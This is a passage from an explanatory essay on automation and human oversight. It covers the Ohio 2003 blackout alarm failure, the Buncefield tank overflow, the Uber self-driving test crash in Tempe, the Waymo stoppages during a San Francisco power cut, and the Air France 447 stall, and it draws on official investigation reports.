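On 16 November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group that works to reduce accidents in private and other non-airline flying, warned pilots about relying too much on cockpit automation. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that the committee was concerned about controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. Eastern 401 was an accident of this kind. General aviation has about 40 such accidents in a typical year, and roughly half are fatal.

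The committee warned that an autopilot can mask ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor while it holds heading or altitude. The ice problem also appears in Degani's book. A pilot flying by hand would have to keep raising the nose to hold altitude, and would probably feel that something was wrong. With altitude hold on, the altimeter reading stays steady while the airspeed falls.

Here the automation does what the pilot asked, whereas at Miami and San Francisco it had stopped doing what the crew expected. A glance at the altitude is falsely reassuring, because the pilot also has to check airspeed, trim and fuel, often with nobody else on board to help. Some light-aircraft autopilots also cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain, so they will hold a selected altitude straight into a hill.

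The committee advised pilots to learn their autopilot's limits, know how to disconnect it quickly and fly by hand regularly. It did not advise against automation, and it credited better cockpit technology with helping to reduce these accidents. Walsh's article gives no figure for how many of the accidents involved an autopilot, but the evidence about weather is firmer. In the committee's study of 41 accidents, 11 pilots had continued under visual flight rules into conditions that required instruments, and all 11 accidents were fatal.

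## Control rooms that did not know their alarms had failed: Ohio 2003 and Buncefield 2005

The people running an electricity grid or a fuel depot have far more readings than anyone can watch, so they depend on alarms to flag the ones that need attention. A broken alarm is as silent as a working one when nothing is wrong, and operators in Ohio in 2003 and at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005 did not realize that their alarms had stopped working.

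### FirstEnergy loses its alarms

FirstEnergy, an electricity company, ran the high-voltage grid in northern Ohio. Its computers collected readings from power stations and substations. Its alarm software alerted the operators when a switch changed position or a measurement, such as a line's voltage, went outside its limits.

The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. According to the official investigation report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software then stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn its operators of this failure. The rest of the system still collected accurate readings and passed them to neighboring control rooms. FirstEnergy's operators could have found those readings only by searching many screens by hand, and they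 did not know they needed to.

At 2:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over all its programs, including the stalled alarm software, and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on several paper charts began drawing flat lines, but the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

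The failing servers automatically paged the computer support staff, who did not tell the operators. At 3:08 the support staff finished restarting the main server. Its diagnostics showed that every program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff thought they had solved the problem and did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through.

### Power lines and phone calls

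The grid had little spare capacity that afternoon. A large generating unit on Lake Erie had shut down at 1:31, and northern Ohio was importing more power to replace it. Then the lines carrying that power began to touch trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. When a line touches a tree, it short-circuits and automatic switches disconnect it. The power moves to other lines, which heat up and sag.

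| Time (p.m.) | Major line lost | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44 percent | Tree |
| 3:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88 percent | Tree |
| 3:41 | Star-South Canton | 93 percent | Tree |
| 4:05 | Sammis-Star | About 120 percent | Overload |

There had been an early warning at 2:27, when the Star-South Canton line briefly disconnected and reconnected. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighboring utility that owned the other end of the line, called five minutes later to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had no record of the event. AEP called again at 3:19, after its equipment on site had confirmed the event, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own evidence as a fluke.

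More calls came from 3:35 on. Staff at power stations reported voltage spikes, and the operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times, more worried each time. FirstEnergy's operators began to believe something was wrong, but one of them guessed it was "somebody else's problem".

At 3:42 an operator told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." The remark came 88 minutes after the last alarm and is the first evidence that anyone in the control room suspected a problem with the system. Around 3:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the grid. But when another organization called at 3:56 about an overloaded FirstEnergy line, the operators thought AEP must have lost major equipment.

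### How the blackout reached 50 million people

After the three lines were lost, their power shifted onto a network of smaller ones. Sixteen of these eventually failed, and parts of Akron went dark. Just before 4:06, Sammis-Star, the last major route into northern Ohio from the east, also disconnected. Its protective equipment had measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would in a short circuit, though no tree had touched the line.

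The power that Sammis-Star had carried moved onto lines in neighboring areas. Protective switches there disconnected overloaded lines and generators to save them from damage, and each disconnection put more strain on those still connected. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

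The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the cascade by deliberately cutting off customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of the company's total demand that afternoon, before Sammis-Star failed. But it thought that by 3:46 even a large cut might have been too late. The operators first suspected their computers at 3:42, so they had about four minutes in which a cut was fairly sure to work. If the alarms had worked, they would have learned of the first lost line at 3:05. They would still have had to recognize how serious it was, and the company had never trained them on a simulator for an emergency like this.

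### A fault that lasted milliseconds

General Electric (GE), which had supplied the software, took about eight weeks to find the fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes it as a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act at the same moment. Two parts of the program had gained permission to change the same data. Their changes corrupted it, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. The two had to act within milliseconds of each other, and GE's engineers reproduced the failure only by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms.

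A GE manager said the software had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years in a single control room, without showing the bug. The manager doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, blamed the makers of critical systems for ignoring a large body of research on how to build reliable software.

Both may be right, but FirstEnergy could have prepared for a loss of alarms without knowing about this bug. Its alarm software had failed before in other ways, and one employee who had worked as an operator told investigators that such failures were not unusual. A separate device that detected when alarms stopped working would have caught this failure whatever its cause.

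GE sent a software fix to more than 100 utilities. In a press release, GE Energy (2004) objected to news reports that implied its software had caused the blackout. The software did not cause the lines to touch trees, but its failure kept the operators from learning about the line failures while they still had time to act. FirstEnergy installed the fix and brought forward its plans to replace the system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

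### Tank 912 at Buncefield

Buncefield, in Hertfordshire, was the fifth-largest fuel distribution site in the United Kingdom. The oil companies Total and Chevron jointly owned the part where the accident began, and Total ran it day to day. At 6:50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold six million litres.

A gauge measured the petrol level in the tank and displayed it in the control room. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the two British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards, says that the display "flatlined" while the tank kept filling. The gauge had three alarms set at increasing heights, but all three used the stuck reading, so none could sound. For part of the night, the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres would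 have flowed in after the gauge stuck and before the tank overflowed at 5:37.

The petrol spilled from vents in the roof and formed a white cloud of vapor about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and alerted the staff, and somebody pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet so early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire report finds* puts the total cost at more than £1 billion.

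The gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called in Motherwell Control Systems, the maintenance contractor, which never properly identified the cause. Staff logged only some of these failures, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

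### Backups that did not help

A second safety device only helps if it still works when the first one fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that a gauge sticks on one filling in 50 and a separate switch fails on one in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both will happen on about one filling in 50,000. But if somebody has left the switch disabled, the tank is unprotected on one filling in 50. The second case resembles what happened at Buncefield.

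Tank 912 had a separate high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarms. If the petrol rose that far, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight, triggering the switch to sound an alarm and close the pipeline valves. Staff tested the switch by raising a lever. Afterwards they were supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was only for detecting when a tank was running low, which Tank 912 did not need.

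TAV Engineering, which made the switch, did not explain this to its customers. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to stop tampering, and installed the switch without one. The switch could therefore pass its test and then stop working as soon as the lever dropped.

The tank display screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop either of the two pipelines that other sites controlled, including the one filling Tank 912, supervisors had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighboring site.

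In Ohio, FirstEnergy's backup server protected against a hardware failure but not a software failure, because it ran the same program in the same stalled state. The company also had a program that calculated the effects of losing another line or generator. That program had caused problems since 1995, so staff ran it manually when they had doubts about the grid, but nobody used it that afternoon.

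The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the grid across a much wider region, had separate computers and should have provided an independent check. But at about 12:15 its program for calculating the state of the grid began giving bad results. To fix it, an analyst switched off its automatic runs, then forgot to switch them on again and went to lunch. Colleagues found the mistake at about 2:40, but wrong information about another line kept the program from working for another hour. MISO received signals from FirstEnergy's switches as the lines failed, but its operators had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the signals.

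### Waiting for the alarm

At Buncefield, the eight supervisors used the alarms to decide when to stop filling a tank. Each did this differently, sometimes letting the level pass the second alarm and occasionally the third. Written procedures did not specify whether this was ever acceptable. The supervisors had come to use an alarm meant to warn of a mistake as a routine signal, much as the pilots in NASA's reports had with the altitude alert. If it failed, they lost both their usual signal to stop and the warning that they had missed it.

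The Ohio operators did not use alarms as a routine signal in this way, but they treated the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing was wrong on the grid, and gave it more weight than a phone call from the utility at the other end of a transmission line. This automation bias led to omission errors like those in Skitka's experiments.

Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, told The Register, "If we see a system that's behaving abnormally well, we should probably be suspicious." That is reasonable advice on a hot afternoon when the grid is strained and some alarms are normal. But operators can also be wrongly suspicious, as they were at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they overruled safety equipment that was working correctly.

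### What the staff could have known

By about 3:20, FirstEnergy's operators together had enough clues to suspect that their alarms had failed. Several remote terminals had failed, a technician had reported one of them at 2:36, the charts were flat, and AEP had called twice about an event missing from FirstEnergy's records. But the operators rarely shared what they heard. The person responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The room also had no wall map showing which lines were in service, although many other grid control rooms had one.

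It is less clear that an operator should have understood AEP's calls immediately. Star-South Canton had reconnected within moments, so anyone who checked its status at 2:32 or 3:19 would have found it in service, as expected. The useful clue was that the computer had no record of an event that another company had confirmed. At 3:19, a wider search would also have shown that Harding-Chamberlin was out.

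The computer staff were better placed to warn of the failure. The task force wrote that these staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but FirstEnergy said they did not learn of the alarm failure until the operator called at 3:42. Asking the control room about the alarms after the restart at 3:08 would probably have revealed the failure.

The Buncefield supervisors had good reason to distrust the gauge, and one of them had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. But on the night of the accident, the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the only screen, and supervisors could see only one tank fully at a time. Evidence also suggests that they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. A supervisor who opened the right window would have seen a believable level, and would have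 had to remember an earlier reading to realize that it wasn't changing.

They had much less reason to doubt the high-level switch, because it had gone through its periodic tests and nobody on the site knew what the padlock was for. The definition of complacency covers their reliance on a gauge that stuck every week but not their trust in the switch.

### Pressure and neglect

The amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, with much of the growth coming after a neighboring terminal closed in 2002. Storage space was so short that staff diverted deliveries between tanks to keep them from overflowing. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, and with overtime they could work 84 hours in a week. They had no direct information about the flow in the two outside pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling Tank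 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without their knowledge.

The supervisors added to the pressure themselves by resisting the hiring of another supervisor, which would have reduced their overtime pay. But managers had plenty of warning that the workload was too high. The operations manager had offered to resign over the workload shortly before the accident. The board of the company that owned the site met twice a year and never examined the safety report that a contractor had written for it.

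British courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page from the Health and Safety Executive, one of the two regulators. TAV and Motherwell were fined £1,000 each. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and "a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety", and said that prosecutors had not presented cost-cutting as a major part of their case. "Complacent" here describes how companies managed equipment over months, not a supervisor's state of mind at 3 a.m.

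The Ohio investigation described long-standing neglect, including poor emergency training and no procedure for telling operators when their monitoring tools had failed. It found less evidence of people rushing to keep up production. FirstEnergy trimmed the trees under its lines every five years, which was normal for the industry, but a study for the investigators concluded that the industry's normal practice was inadequate.

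### Checking that the alarms still work

One remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm system sends every few seconds to a separate device, which alerts the operators if the signal stops. The signal has to show that the alarm program is working, not just running. FirstEnergy's program was caught in an endless loop, and diagnostics correctly reported that it was still running. A better test sends an artificial fault through the whole system at regular intervals and confirms that an alarm reaches the operator's desk. The alert must also go to the people who depend on the alarms. When FirstEnergy's servers failed, they paged only the computer staff.

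For a tank gauge, the equivalent is to compare the level with the amount of fuel going in. At 550 cubic metres an hour, Tank 912 would gain about 9 percent of its capacity every hour, so software could detect a stuck reading within minutes. The Competent Authority reported that later versions of Buncefield's gauge system could raise an alarm for this kind of mismatch, but the site had not upgraded.

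The report also repeated advice from an inquiry into the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion that protection against overfilling should be independent of the normal gauge and should not rely on a person responding to an alarm. Tank 912's high-level switch was designed to meet both conditions. After the Buncefield accident, TAV added a pin that stops the switch's lever from dropping below horizontal. The pin is a better safeguard than the padlock, which someone has to remember to put back.

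### Too many alarms, and the standards for managing them

Adding alarms can create the opposite problem, with more going off than operators can handle. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists too many alarms among the failings, and says they made the operators' response less effective. The control system showed a shut valve as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process that might have helped the operators work out what was wrong. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. If an alarm arrives every two seconds and an operator needs ten seconds to read and judge each one, the operator can deal with only six of the 30 that arrive each minute, and the important one may be among the other 24.

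Companies had begun working on the problem by then. Oil companies and equipment makers formed a consortium on abnormal situations in 1994, and in 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) issued a guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, according to a history by the International Society of Automation (ISA). The ISA published its own standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. It treats alarm management as a cycle of work that continues after a company has installed the alarms. An international version, IEC 62682, followed in 2014, and the ISA based its 2016 revision of ISA-18.2 on it.

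The current edition of the international standard for alarm systems dates from December 2022, and its text should remain stable until 2027, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's listing (IEC, 2022). European standards bodies adopted it in January 2023, so some documents date it 2023. The standard covers the design, operation and maintenance of alarm systems, including alarms from separate safety equipment (IEC, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, 2023). Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported a new edition of EEMUA Publication 191 in December 2024. The new edition aligns the guide's terms with the standards and adds advice on remote sites (Tank Storage, *New Edition of EEMUA 191 Released*).

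These documents are for process industries such as refining and chemicals, so they apply more directly to a fuel depot than to a power grid. The task force made 46 recommendations for the grid. The first was to replace the industry's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

Total's head office had given Buncefield a safety manual that required a list of critical equipment, but head office provided little guidance or staff time to draw one up, and the resulting list was inaccurate. The Competent Authority concluded that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had put the manual into practice.

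## The human back-up in a self-driving car: Tempe 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. Herzberg's death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle.

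### From detection to impact

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian.

The software sorted each object it detected into a type (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and used the type and the object's past movements to predict its path. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the past movements. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change of type the software treated her as a new object with no history, and usually as a stationary one. It also did not allow for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

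| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
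| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Partly in the path, so the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; hard braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for unusually hard or abrupt braking. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

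A rough calculation suggests that removing the one-second pause would have helped only a little. Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have slowed only from 39 mph to a little over 30. Without that limit, braking at the software's maximum force would have cut the impact speed to less than 20 mph. The software lost more time in the four seconds before the pause, when it was tracking Herzberg without predicting that she would cross in front of the car.

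The Volvo had its own emergency braking system that could recognize pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down substantially.

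### Where the operator was looking

A camera in the car recorded Vasquez's face. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent nearly 11 of them, or 34 percent, looking down toward the bottom of the center console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap of the test route.

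The back-up driver last looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and kept looking down for about five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The road had street lights, and nothing blocked the view.

What Vasquez was looking at is disputed. Records from a video service show that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators log unusual events, but it recorded no interaction at the time. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right,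 Uber's messages helped distract her, but she was still not watching the road.

### One operator, the same loop and few checks

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, the company introduced a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it gave both jobs to the driver. This allowed it to run more cars. Some competitors, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

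The remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had nobody else in the car to spot a hazard or object to phone use. Skitka's experiments with pairs of students give some reason to doubt that a second person would have noticed Herzberg. But an operator would find it harder to watch television for half an hour with a colleague in the car.

The test route was an 11.2-mile loop. Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in total. The software was not designed to expect pedestrians who cross in the middle of the road. Uber's operator training included practice with them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

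Uber banned phone use and had cameras that could detect it, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Even with so few checks, managers knew that operators broke the rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

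### What the board said about complacency

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against operators' automation complacency. It called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

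In a separate finding, the board called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It said Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk" or develop effective measures to control it. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called Uber complacent too. He thought the company made the same mistake as Vasquez when it removed the second person from the car because everything was going so well.

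Investigators often have to infer complacency from the accident it is supposed to explain, but here a camera recorded how little Vasquez watched the road. The reason is less certain. In laboratory studies, people missed a machine's failures mainly when they had other work to do. Vasquez's job gave her little else to do, but she apparently brought a competing task with her. Seventy-three uneventful laps may have made that seem safe, as Landsberg argued, but she could also have done it out of boredom.

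Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. A new camera sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

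### The criminal case

Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday. The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that, with only one employee in the car, "it was not a question of if but when" such a crash would happen. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

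### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can similarly absorb the legal and moral blame, despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed it and decided how to use it.

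Elish used the Tempe crash as an example. Early headlines said that a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. After the release of a video showing Vasquez looking down, reporters began to treat her as the cause, and within days the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish thought it reasonable to ask whether anyone should have been given Vasquez's job, since people are known to be bad at taking over suddenly from a machine.

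Some accidents with automated systems don't fit the idea. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The machine had indicated to its operators that it had not delivered the dose, so they could not have known about the fault. Months of inquiry had already placed the blame on the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

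Vasquez's position differed from that of the Therac-25 operators because she could see the road and could have taken control at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel. Uber paid and trained her to watch for exactly this kind of failure, and told her not to use a phone. These facts are the strength of the prosecutors' case. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, county attorney Rachel Mitchell said that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets".

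The NTSB could consistently show how badly people supervise automation and conclude that Vasquez caused the crash, though an analysis on the website Visual Expert calls this a contradiction. Most people's attention would wander on a 73rd lap, but Vasquez looked down for a third of the trip, which goes well beyond an ordinary lapse. Elish's idea fits the outcome of the case better than it fits Vasquez's control of the car. Vasquez neglected a real duty, but Uber had decided to depend on her performing it with hardly any checks, and only she faced charges.

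### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars drive themselves but can request help from remote staff in uncertain situations. Nobody has to watch an uneventful road, but the staff must be able to keep up with the requests.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day,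 but these requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the resulting backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

A modest rise in requests can cause long delays. In an invented example, staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises that to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately may answer a car that cannot move until another one does.

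Uber's car kept going unless a person intervened, while a Waymo car that asked for confirmation waited for a reply. Waiting is much safer for a pedestrian in front of the car, but it caused trouble when many cars stopped at once, as with Facebook's servers. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

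Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews. Queues should be shorter if the cars send fewer requests, but people will then check fewer of the cars' decisions.

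The change may not help in every emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. More remote staff would not help a car that has lost its connection to them, so the car needs to be able to get out of the way by itself.

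*Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reported that robotaxis are safer than human drivers and that the gap is widest in Phoenix, the metropolitan area that includes Tempe. But a car that stops and blocks a fire engine may never appear in crash statistics. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to the San Francisco blackout by requiring proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

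## Skills that fade when the machine does the work: Air France 447 and a study of endoscopists

Rafaela Vasquez knew how to drive, but she was looking away when the Tempe crash happened. The pilots of Air France flight 447 noticed at once that their autopilot had switched off, and they took over within seconds. They then stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic even though its engines and controls were working. The official investigation only partly supports skill loss as the explanation, although the crash looks like a clear case of what Bainbridge had predicted for people who seldom do the work themselves.

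### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. Shortly after 2 a.m. universal time, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, and entering a belt of tropical storms. The captain had just gone to rest. The junior co-pilot, who had 2,936 flight hours, was flying, and the senior co-pilot, who had 6,547, sat in the captain's seat.

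At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes that measure an airliner's speed by sensing the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The computers rejected the readings, stopped controlling engine thrust, and switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

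At first the pilots had little to do beyond keeping the wings level. Alternate law would have held the aircraft close to level flight without anyone pitching the nose up or down, and the correct speed returned to the left-hand display after 29 seconds. But the junior co-pilot made large side-to-side inputs and pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees to 11 in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and quickly lost speed.

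The senior co-pilot called out that they had lost the speeds and began reading messages from a screen, then noticed the climb and told the junior co-pilot several times to descend. The junior co-pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", began to sound continuously. The junior co-pilot set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

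The stall warning stopped at almost the moment the captain came back, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning depended on sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers treated those sensors as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which it often was now that the aircraft was moving forward so slowly. When the junior co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, the co-pilot then mistakenly pulled the nose up again, and the warning stopped.

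This design fault probably confused the captain, who had missed the start of the emergency. It does not explain how the aircraft stalled, because the alarm had worked for most of the preceding minute. The BEA thought that by the time the alarm cut out, only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

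### Lost skill, or skill the pilots never had

Some of the evidence points to skill loss. The BEA called the junior co-pilot's first movements of the controls abrupt and excessive, and found weaknesses in how both co-pilots flew the aircraft by hand. After several earlier accidents and incidents, an internal Air France safety report had described some long-haul pilots' flying ability as poor. Pilots do most of their hand flying near the ground, so long flights give them little practice. In the six months before the accident, the junior co-pilot had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings, or one every 23 hours.

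But the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, so they had not learned the skill in the first place. Their stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning sounds is wider, and they knew the warning was coming. Automation still contributed, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise, so pilots get no experience of flying it by hand. Bainbridge worried about later generations of plant operators for much the same reason.

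Surprise made the situation worse. The autopilot had disconnected without warning during a calm phase of the flight, and the junior co-pilot was already uneasy about the weather. The BEA considered his large first reaction fairly easy to understand, but found it harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. It offered several possible explanations, including that he may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level or may have been acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

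The BEA compared the behavior of other crews that had lost their speed readings in cruise. None had carried out the emergency maneuver for unreliable speed, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They came to no harm because they stayed close to their original altitude, whereas flight 447 climbed. The crew of flight 447 also misjudged the fault and doubted the alarm, but most of the other crews did too, so a lack of skill in this one crew cannot explain those mistakes.

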